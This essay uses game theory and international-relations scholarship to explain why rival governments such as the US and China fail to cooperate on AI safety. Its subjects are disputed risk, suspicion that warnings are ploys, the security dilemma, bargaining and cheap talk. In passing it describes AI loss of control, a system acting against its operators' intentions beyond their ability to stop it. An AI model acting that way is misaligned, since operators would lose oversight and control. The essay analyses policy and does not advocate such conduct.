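# Disagreement about shared dangers, and the suspicion that a rival's safety warnings are a ploy

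## How can rivals who face the same danger fail to cooperate?

A shared danger is a harm that would hit both of two rivals whichever of them caused it. Nuclear war was such a danger for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Many AI researchers and executives fear another, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Two governments that face a shared danger have a reason to hold back together, but they often keep racing. They may disagree about how large the danger is, or one may suspect that the other's warnings are meant to slow it down.

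Both obstacles came up over three days in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow down in improving AI models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. On Sunday, President Donald Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He wanted to keep the American lead over China, and he has warned that regulating AI would help the Chinese, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). On Monday, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, asked about Amodei's essay, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance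 of AI.

Amodei's essay is a safety appeal, meaning a public or diplomatic call for restraint or cooperation on the grounds of a shared danger. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took it as a ploy, meaning a safety appeal made mainly to slow, bind or discredit a rival, whether or not the danger is real. The newspaper could point to Amodei's request that Washington keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, which ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) noted.

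### Disagreement and suspicion

Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' fears as "overblown or self-serving", as Garekar (2026) puts it in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The first charge is about AI, and the second is about the executives' motives. People who think the fears are overblown differ from the executives in risk perception, meaning how likely and how bad they believe the danger to be, and tests or accidents could in principle change their minds. But no laboratory result is direct evidence of whether the fears are self-serving, and a result from the suspect's own laboratory may only deepen the suspicion.

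Doubts about a danger and suspicion of a rival's motives reinforce each other. A government that thinks a danger is small has to explain why its rival keeps talking about it, and a hidden motive is an easy explanation. If a government instead starts by assuming a hidden motive, it will discount the rival's evidence, so its estimate of the danger stays low.

Crossing the two questions, whether the danger is real and whether the speaker is sincere, gives four cases.

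| | The speaker believes the warning and gives it for that reason | The speaker gives it mainly to slow, bind or discredit the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | An honest and true warning | A ploy that happens to be true |
| **The danger is not real** | An honest mistake | A ploy that rests on a false alarm |

A listener who discovers that a speaker has a selfish motive for warning of a danger has learned very little about whether the danger is real. A speaker who stands to gain from alarm would raise it whether or not the danger existed, so the warning is weaker evidence than it would be from a neutral party, especially when the speaker loses nothing by giving it and it commits nobody to anything. The selfish motive still doesn't make the warning evidence against the danger.

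A real speaker's warning can also fit both sincere fear and self-interest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official can read that as an admission that the plan serves America, but someone who was sincerely frightened might well write the same sentence to win over Americans worried about China. When both motives lead to the same policy, outsiders can't easily tell which came first.

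### The security dilemma

A government can have good reason to suspect its rival's appeals. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why with an idea called the security dilemma. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each state protects itself, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe, often unintentionally. Jervis (2001) added in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state sure of its rival's good intentions today cannot be sure they will last, or guarantee that its own will.

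Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships would be at Britain's mercy in every quarrel. Britain's intentions hardly mattered, because the ships it needed for defense could also be used to attack.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to separate this problem from plain greed. A band of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can run off after a rabbit, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order:

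1. everyone waits, and they share the stag;
2. he chases a rabbit while the others wait;
3. everyone chases rabbits;
4. he waits while another man chases a rabbit.

In a stag hunt, all the hunters want the stag most, but they can still lose it if each doubts that the others will stay. A hunter who voices this doubt makes things worse, because he gives the others reason to expect that he will leave, and therefore a reason to leave before he does.

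In a stag hunt where the stag stands for escaping a shared danger and the rabbit for racing ahead, suspicion alone can prevent cooperation between two governments that agree about the danger. Disagreement can prevent it by changing what a government prefers. A government that thinks the danger is slight would rather race while its rival holds back than have both hold back, the reverse of the top two preferences in a stag hunt. If both governments have these preferences, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only rational choice in a single round is to race.

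States caught in a security dilemma tend to suspect that friendly gestures are meant to make them lower their guard, and a safety appeal looks like a friendly gesture. The state making the appeal often fails to see that it may arouse suspicion. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Acheson thought the treaty was so plainly defensive that he treated any objection to it as an admission of guilt. A government that knows its own warning is sincere can likewise take a rival's doubts as proof that the rival has something to hide.

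### Two models and their advice to the listener

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two opposite ways such misreadings lead to conflict. In the spiral model, each side mistakes the other's defensive moves for aggression. In the deterrence model, an aggressor takes the other side's concessions for weakness.

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes for a 2017 MIT course on American foreign policy, describes two ways conflict can escalate. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better, but the other state becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until two countries with minor differences are close to war. The model's remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when a state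 makes a concession to an aggressor. The aggressor believes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes more of them, and when the other state finally refuses to concede more, the aggressor doesn't believe it. The remedy in this model is to stand firm from the start.

Jervis was writing about threats and concessions, but his advice also applies to warnings. A listener who accepts the spiral model should assume the rival is about as frightened as it sounds. Responding with some restraint may calm the rival, while calling its fear propaganda gives it another reason to arm. A listener who accepts the deterrence model should assume the rival wants something. Granting the restraint it asks for would teach it that raising alarms works, and it would raise more of them.

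In 1973, the Americans took Soviet warnings of war as threats. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev visited President Nixon in California and argued that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable, and his foreign minister later said that war could break out there at any time. The two powers had agreed to consult each other when peace was in danger, and Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thought the Soviets may well have believed they were doing so. But when war came that autumn, the Americans felt that Moscow had broken the spirit of détente by failing to warn them.

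Jervis argued that frightened states and aggressive states both exist, and that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about which kind of state they are facing, not about theory. Behavior seldom settles the question, because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act. Even a visible spiral of hostility is weak evidence that the states involved are merely frightened. American and Japanese hostility rose step by step through the 1930s, but Jervis attributed this to incompatible aims, since Japan would sooner risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. A spiral can also occur without a mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes a kind in which a state knows that protecting itself threatens others and does it anyway.

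### Why the leader and the follower hear different things

Even rivals who agree about the danger and believe each other may be unwilling to pause, because a pause would affect them differently. Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead of a follower and both move at the same speed. If both stop for six months, the gap is still twelve months when they start again. The gap shrinks to six months if only the leader stops, and grows to eighteen if only the follower does.

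The leader can therefore propose a joint pause without giving up its place. The follower, which may have hoped to speed up and overtake, takes this as a proposal to keep it in second place for longer. Amodei's assurance about the American lead makes a slowdown acceptable in Washington but also gives Beijing a reason to refuse it.

The leader worries that the follower will cheat. If the follower secretly works through the six months, a leader who was twelve months ahead is still in front, but one who was only two months ahead is now four months behind. Jervis made the general point that a state can risk trusting a rival when being cheated would not endanger it, since it has time to see what the rival does before it must respond. American officials and scientists fought over whether the United States had that much room when they considered a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which they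 called "the super". Opponents thought the American margin was wide enough that even a Soviet lead on the super would not endanger the country. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could agree completely about the bomb's destructive power and still disagree about how far the United States could safely fall behind.

Sometimes no amount of reassurance would help. Jervis observed that if two states each feel safe only with the larger army, their willingness to leave each other alone does not solve the problem. He called the extreme form a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology or the fear of a shift in relative power prevents that bargain. The two countries may be in such a dilemma if AI is a contest with a permanent winner, as Trump's remarks in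 Ireland imply, but probably not if second place is tolerable. People who agree entirely about the risk of losing control can still disagree about what winning would bring.

### The cost of each error

A listener who hears a rival's safety warning can make two mistakes. The first is to believe a ploy and fall behind by holding back while the rival continues. Every player in a stag hunt ranks this outcome last, and Jervis thought that fear of it drives the security dilemma more than anything else. The second is to dismiss a true warning, in which case both sides suffer the harm.

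Suppose the harm would be ten times as bad as the lost ground, the listener's restraint would prevent it, and the listener loses ground by holding back only if the warning is false. Restraint is then the better bet if the listener thinks the warning has more than a one in eleven chance of being true. If the harm would be only twice as bad, the threshold rises to one in three. These assumptions favor restraint, because a rival that races on anyway can leave the listener with both the lost ground and the harm.

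Jervis suggested that Europe suffered from both errors between the wars. France saw Germany as the greater threat, kept a large army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. In the 1920s, this may have increased the hostility it feared. The British believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its place, but Jervis judged that it "helped destroy Europe".

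He thought that states are more often too suspicious than too trusting. They think well of their own conduct, so they miss how threatening it looks, and they notice a new missile more readily than a quiet withdrawal. The departure of Soviet troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West. This was his expert judgment, not the result of counting cases. He pointed out that historians study quarrels more than peaceful relations, and that a state's intentions may remain obscure even after its archives open.

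Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that if Americans were unsure of Soviet intentions they should build more arms, since the worst that could happen was some wasted money. His argument leaves out the risk that arms might frighten a state that had meant no harm. Assuming that a rival's warning is a ploy whenever there is doubt has the same flaw, because the skeptic loses far more than money if the danger is real.

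Jervis advised governments to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their guess about the adversary is wrong, and he admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how. The hard case is a warning that is both a ploy and true, because a government loses ground if it accepts the rival's terms and suffers the harm if it ignores the danger. It can, however, respond to the danger and the terms separately, by having its own scientists investigate whether the danger is real while it bargains hard over who has to slow down and by how much.

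## How much must rivals agree about a danger before they can cooperate?

Two governments can disagree widely about a danger and still hold back together, provided each thinks that restraint is worth its price. A government that weighs only its own costs and benefits will accept joint restraint if

expected fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss it fears ≥ cost of restraint.

The condition depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent whether or not anybody pauses will refuse a pause, however frightened it is, because it expects no reduction. The condition also assumes that both sides keep to the agreement.

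In a constructed example, each of two states loses 5 by accepting restraint and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Either state will accept if it expects restraint to cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 5 percentage points, because 5 percent of 100 is 5. State A expects a cut of 20 points, for a net gain of 15. State B expects a cut of only 2 points, for a net loss of 3, so it refuses.

The distance between the two estimates doesn't matter in itself. Both rivals would accept if A expected a fall of 90 points and B a fall of 6, but both would refuse if A expected 4 and B expected 3, even though they would nearly agree. B could also accept without changing its estimate of 2 points if it came to think that it would lose 250 in a catastrophe.

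### Paying the reluctant state

A could pay B to join. B needs at least 3 and A would give up to 15, so any payment in that range leaves neither state worse off by its own estimate. The payment might be money, trade terms or, in the case of AI, access to advanced chips.

But once A can pay B to join, B gains by understating its fear. Suppose B privately expects a fall of 8 points. It would gain 3 by joining without payment. If it persuades A that it expects a fall of only 2, and they settle on a payment of 9, it gains 12. A therefore can't assume that B is as unworried as it seems.

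A might offer nothing in the hope that B is bluffing. If B is bluffing and gives in, A gains the full 15, but if B means what it says, there is no deal and A gains nothing. Paying 9 would leave A with a gain of 6 in either case. A therefore does better to refuse whenever it puts the chance of a bluff above 40 percent, but if it refuses and B was not bluffing, both states lose a deal that would have benefited them.

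A also has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Each point that A adds to B's estimate reduces the smallest payment B will accept by 1, and at 5 points B will join without payment. So even when both are telling the truth, B has as much reason to doubt A's warnings as A has to doubt B's claim that the danger is small.

### The least worried party sets the limit

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal stated a general version of B's veto, the "law of the least ambitious program". It says that when an arrangement needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006), which quotes the law, lists its assumptions: states decide by unanimous consent, act on the consequences they expect,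 and care only about their own payoffs. The last assumption is optimistic for rivals. If A pays B the minimum of 3, A gains 12 and B breaks even, so a B that minds A's gains will demand more.

Underdal later restricted the veto to parties that an agreement can't do without. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. Hovi and Sprinz describe other ways around a reluctant party. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious government in European talks on emissions from large combustion plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave way. Unanimity can also protect a strict measure once it exists. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but no single member could lift them afterwards.

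Most of these workarounds need a third party or an institution that binds its members. When only two powers matter, neither has allies in the talks for the other to buy off, and if either can walk out, a strict agreement lasts only as long as the less worried power wants it. The two powers can still use side payments, but those create incentives to mislead.

The less worried state also limits how much monitoring an agreement can include. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. The pause can hold if neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter secret work than it gains from cooperating. In the constructed example, suppose B now expects a fall of 8 points and so gains 3 from cooperating. If monitoring takes 4 points from each state, B drops out, although A would still be 11 ahead.

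In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring rises during the pause because growing computing power would let a country that cheated catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. With his illustrative numbers, the pause can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. He takes each country's payoffs as given, so these times would be shorter if either country came to think the danger was smaller.

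### Equal fear, unequal positions

A pause takes away the follower's chance to overtake, so the follower must fear the danger more than the leader does before it will stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this with a model in which two states choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both states. The model measures that harm relative to the benefit of winning safely.

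The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all race between equally matched states that have little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. A joint pause becomes stable once both states think the catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if it thought the catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.

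Now suppose one state has a lead and would win 73 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. The leader will join a pause if it thinks the catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the follower will join only if it thinks the catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad. If both states think it would be twice as bad, they agree completely about the danger, but the follower still races, and the leader then does better to race too.

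Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective number, the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that alarm about AI has been rising in the United States and worldwide, which would move states toward a pause. But a rise in average concern won't produce a pause if the less worried government stays below the level of concern at which it would agree to one.

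Rivals may keep racing even if they agree that the race will leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which each rival expects a net loss after counting the risk of global ruin, but races anyway because being first still looks better than being second. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change those payoffs. In such a race, more agreement about the danger doesn't help unless each state can also make its own restraint depend on the other's.

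### Why honest governments go on disagreeing

Countries sometimes disagree about a danger because they have different stakes in it. One may stand to lose more than the other, or to gain more from the technology, and no exchange of evidence will change that. Disagreement about the probability of harm is more puzzling, because both governments are estimating the same thing.

Rival governments may have started from different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Suppose a laboratory result is three times as likely if advanced AI is dangerous as it is if AI is safe. A government that began at 50 percent should move to 75 percent, and one that began at 2 percent should move to about 6 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. A long record of accidents would eventually bring their estimates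 together, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Rivals may also have seen different evidence, some of it secret. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if their evidence differs. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

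The proof starts from all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. If the first person's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every one of these situations, whatever private evidence that person would have had. The probability of the event across all the situations together therefore equals the first person's estimate. By the same reasoning it equals the second person's, so the two estimates match.

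Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people who think every bias equally likely each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both revise their estimates to one half.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted on Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But the summary can leave out how much evidence lies behind the opinion. Suppose two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. If one then sees a single head and the other sees three heads and a tail, both will put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. When two people's estimates differ and neither knows how many tosses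 the other saw, each may lean toward their own, and they may need to exchange revised estimates several times before they agree.

Knowing the other side's estimate isn't enough to produce agreement either. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4, and catastrophe follows in 1 and 4. The actual situation is 1. A's analyst can tell only whether it is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4, so he puts the risk at a half. B's analyst can tell only whether it is 4, so she rules out 4 and puts the risk at a third. Each can work out the other's figure, yet they disagree. The figures aren't common knowledge, because B's analyst can't exclude situation 3, in which A's analyst would be unsure of her figure.

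Now B's analyst announces her estimate of a third, so everyone can see that she has ruled out 4. If the truth were 3, A's analyst would then know it and drop his estimate to zero. He repeats that it is a half, so she learns that the truth is 1 or 2 and raises her own estimate to a half. They now agree, even though each announced a number the other already knew. They would still disagree if A's analyst had suspected that her estimate of a third was a bargaining position.

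In Aumann's argument, estimates become common knowledge when people tell each other their figures "and trust each other". If honest governments still disagree about a probability after exchanging estimates, they must have different priors, disbelieve each other's reports, or think the other side reasons badly. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard unpleasant information.

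Rival governments can easily have all three problems at once, and bargaining makes the disbelief worse. Suppose government B would be paid for sounding calm, and government A would save money by frightening B. Each knows the other's incentive, so each has good reason to discount the reports that would otherwise bring their estimates together.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments on cooperation against a common loss have mostly studied uncertainty that all the players share, rather than disagreement among them. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member 5 cents, no matter who bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every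 member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed group targets and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. All ten did in a version where the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Then the economists made the threshold uncertain, using a computerized wheel to pick it from between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. None of 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent.

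The value of a chip to its buyer explains the collapse. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nine others buy 15 chips each, a student who buys only 14 saves €1 and loses €15. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip cuts the risk by at most a percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the 5-cent return, a chip that costs €1 is worth at most 20 cents to the student who buys it.

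When only the threshold was uncertain, the students' average proposal rose from 152 chips to 166, but the average group's purchases fell from 151 to 77. In a questionnaire, students said they had meant their proposals to get others to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about a tipping point would still allow cooperation. A student will buy the last €1 chip only if the €15 loss, divided by the width of the range of possible tipping points, is at least the chip's net cost of 95 cents. The range can therefore be no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges, all centered on 150 chips, with 100 students in each.

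| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The results for the narrowest and widest ranges are identical to those of 2012, so they probably shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The new evidence is that cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would still have left it too wide for the students to cooperate. A larger loss would raise the limit. With a loss of €30, the students could have cooperated despite a range of about 31 chips.

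These experiments test shared uncertainty rather than disagreement. Every student saw the same range and knew that the others saw it too, whereas B in the constructed example may be quite sure of its low estimate. The students also had no wish to see one another fall behind. The results still bear on AI, because no one knows at what level of capability control would be lost. Two governments that fully agreed about that uncertainty could each decide that a little more progress was unlikely to reach that level.

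### Players who know different things

A few experiments come closer to disagreement by giving players different information. Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011), in *Crossing the Point of No Return*, put 384 students into groups of four. Each student had ten points and received a signal between 3 and 8. If a group contributed less than the sum of its four signals, every member lost part of their earnings. In some groups all four members received the same signal and knew it, while in others each member saw only their own.

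When failure cost half of their earnings, groups with a common signal succeeded more often than groups with private signals. About 20 percent of choices in the common-signal groups followed the signal exactly, compared with 7 percent in the private-signal groups. Students with private signals often gave more than a low signal required and less than a high one required, which might be fair but made the target hard to hit. When failure cost only 9 percent of earnings, the kind of signal made no difference to success.

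A later study of the same kind of game, *Common and private signals in public goods games* (Levati, 2015), complicates this. It reports that high signals endangered success when they were common but not when they were private. In both cases the signals were parts of one total, so a student with a 3 and a student with an 8 were both right, unlike two governments that put the same risk at 3 percent and 8 percent.

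In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) studied a game in which players could form conflicting estimates of the same threshold. Two players with ten units each earned a shared bonus of 30 if their total contributions reached the threshold, which was equally likely to be 10 or 20. They succeeded 27 percent of the time without further information, and 39 percent when each could buy a private signal that was 90 percent accurate. Two buyers could receive opposite signals, leaving one 90 percent sure that the threshold was high and the other 90 percent sure that it was low.

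Success rose again, to 50 percent, when each player could see whether the other had bought a signal, but not its content. When both had bought one, seeing this raised success from 54 to 69 percent. Players gave more when they saw that their partner had also bought a signal and less when they saw that the partner hadn't.

More information does not always help. Stangenberg and Xu cite a 2024 experiment by Deb and colleagues, in which groups of four with unequal risks could investigate the threshold for a catastrophe. Investigating made cooperation worse, partly because players did not revise their beliefs enough. In the two-player game, a partner's only reason to buy a signal was to choose a contribution, but a government that sees its rival spending heavily on AI safety research has to consider that the work may also make the rival's systems more capable.

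## Why can a rival's true warning carry so little information?

Most warnings between governments are cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and bind nobody. Such talk can be informative even when the listener suspects a bargaining motive. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey part of what it knows, but only in coarse terms.

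### When the listener knows the speaker's bias

In the standard version of the model, only the speaker knows the true danger, d, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After hearing the speaker, the listener chooses a level of restraint, r. The listener wants restraint to match the danger and loses (r − d)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The speaker wants restraint of d + b and loses (r − d − b)². The speaker's bias, b, is how much more restraint the speaker wants from the listener than the listener would choose if it knew the danger. Both sides know b.

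Between rivals, the speaker's bias, b, is above zero whenever the speaker benefits from the listener slowing down. At every level of danger, the speaker wants slightly more restraint from the listener than the danger warrants, because the extra restraint improves the speaker's position in the race. A speaker can have this bias without being a hypocrite. A catastrophe would harm the speaker too, but the listener weighs only the harm to itself, so even a speaker with no interest in the race would want more restraint than the listener would choose alone. A proposal for a joint pause should come with a smaller b than a demand that the listener stop alone, because exaggerating the danger would also slow the speaker's own progress.

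Suppose the speaker wants 0.1 more restraint than the listener does (b = 0.1), and the listener takes every number at face value. A speaker that sees a danger of 0.4 will report 0.5, because that produces the restraint it wants. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1, the speaker will add 0.2, so no exact scale can stay reliable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that vagueness can solve this problem. If the listener responds in only a few fixed ways, the next stronger response may be more than the speaker wants.

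Take two messages, "low" for dangers below a cutoff t and "high" for dangers above it. After "low", the listener knows only that the danger is between 0 and t, so it does best to choose the midpoint, t/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + t)/2. The speaker will use the two words honestly only if it is indifferent between the two responses when the danger is exactly t. It then wants restraint of t + b, which must lie halfway between them:

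t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3, and the listener chooses restraint of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A speaker that sees a danger of 0.2 wants restraint of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".

With more messages, the same condition at every cutoff makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Truthful AI Advisors*. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must be 1, and L must be more than zero, so

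2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the speaker can convey only "low" or "high". Once b reaches 0.25, the speaker can't convey even that distinction, and the listener learns nothing.

| Speaker's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Cutoffs between them | Listener's restraint after the gravest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.87 |
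| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 |

The intervals get longer as the danger rises, so the most serious warnings are the least precise. A speaker with a bias of 0.1 that has found a danger of 0.95 can only say "high", the same word it would use for a danger of 0.35, and the listener responds to both with restraint of 0.65.

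This hurts the speaker too. With b = 0.1, its average loss is 0.093 if it conveys nothing and 0.041 if it can convey "low" and "high", but would be only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth. The listener's average loss falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.031 with the two words.

Rivals can fail to communicate anything at all. If the listener ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every game of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin thought it absurd for people who share a language and have reason to be honest, since listeners ordinarily start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two governments that have dismissed each other's statements for years may be closer to babbling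 than such people are.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues review experiments in which people convey less information as interests diverge, but often more than the theoretical maximum. They also tested eight AI language models as speakers and found an extreme version of this result. At a bias of 0.12, the language models conveyed 0.82 of the available information, where theory allows 0.18. They mostly announced the true number plus their bias, which a listener can undo by subtraction. Trained diplomats with a lot at stake are less likely to be so transparent, so the theory is probably a better guide to them than to students or chatbots.

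### When the listener doubts the speaker's motives

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows exactly how biased the speaker is, but governments usually have to guess. In a constructed example, a rival is either sincere or an opportunist. A sincere rival warns 90 percent of the time when the danger is high and, by mistake, 10 percent of the time when it is low. An opportunist always warns. Before hearing anything, the listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is high.

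| Listener's prior trust that the rival is sincere | Chance of a warning if the danger is high | Chance of a warning if the danger is low | Listener's estimate of high danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 19% | 54% |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 30% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 21% |

The listener that gives its rival a 10 percent chance of being sincere has reasoned correctly. It would almost certainly have heard a warning whether or not the danger was real, so it learns almost nothing from hearing one. Even if the rival was sincere and the danger real, the warning has moved the listener's estimate of the danger by only one percentage point.

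A warning also changes what the listener thinks of the speaker. Suppose two listeners both start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is sincere. One is a skeptic who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is high, while the other is worried and puts that chance at 80 percent. The skeptic expects a sincere rival to warn only 26 percent of the time, because there is probably nothing to warn about in the skeptic's view. An opportunist would always warn, so after one warning the skeptic's trust in the rival falls to about 21 percent. The worried listener expects a sincere rival to warn 74 percent of the time, so that listener's trust falls only to about 43 percent.

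Disagreement about danger and distrust of the rival therefore reinforce each other as obstacles to cooperation. The two listeners began with the same opinion of the rival and heard the same words, but because they disagreed about the danger, they now disagree about the rival's honesty. If the rival then warns of an unrelated danger that both consider 20 percent likely, the worried listener raises that estimate to 28 percent and the skeptic only to 23. Before the first warning, both would have raised it to 30.

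Repeated warnings don't help. Suppose a sincere rival studies the danger afresh before each statement, with the same chances of warning. After five warnings in a row, the skeptic puts the probability of high danger at 28 percent, slightly lower than after one, and its trust in the rival has fallen to 11 percent. Even if the danger were high, a sincere rival would have had a 41 percent chance of staying silent at least once, so the skeptic treats five straight warnings as evidence that the rival is insincere. A sincere rival that foresees this may withhold a true warning to save its credibility for later.

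A warning can even reduce the listener's fear. An opportunist might raise false alarms freely but keep quiet about half of the real dangers, for fear that its own public would make it stop too. A listener with only 10 percent trust in the rival would then lower its estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 13 after hearing a warning. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a similar effect in politics, where negative information about a candidate can improve a voter's already good opinion of the candidate. Others had attributed this to motivated reasoning, but the paper identifies scenarios in which a rational voter would react the same way. So a government that grows more relaxed after a rival's warning isn't necessarily prejudiced, although psychological discounting may well add to its reaction.

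### Why governments misrepresent what they know

Rivals with different private information should be able to avoid many costly conflicts by sharing it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that the desire for a good bargain stops them. Governments want to avoid war, but they also have reasons to exaggerate some things and hide others to get better terms.

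In Fearon's model, state A can seize some of what is in dispute, and state B must then accept the loss or fight. Only B knows how willing it is to fight. Before A moves, B can announce what it would fight for. If A took less after a fierce announcement, B would make one whether it meant it or not, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved that, unless A chooses at random how much to take, it takes the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

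B does worse than Crawford and Sobel's speaker because B wants A to take as little as possible in every case. Their speaker wants only slightly more restraint than the danger warrants, so a gross exaggeration would backfire. A rival that would like the listener to stop entirely, however small the danger, is in B's position. A rival that also fears what would happen if the listener stopped, or needs the listener's technology to advance, has some reason to be accurate.

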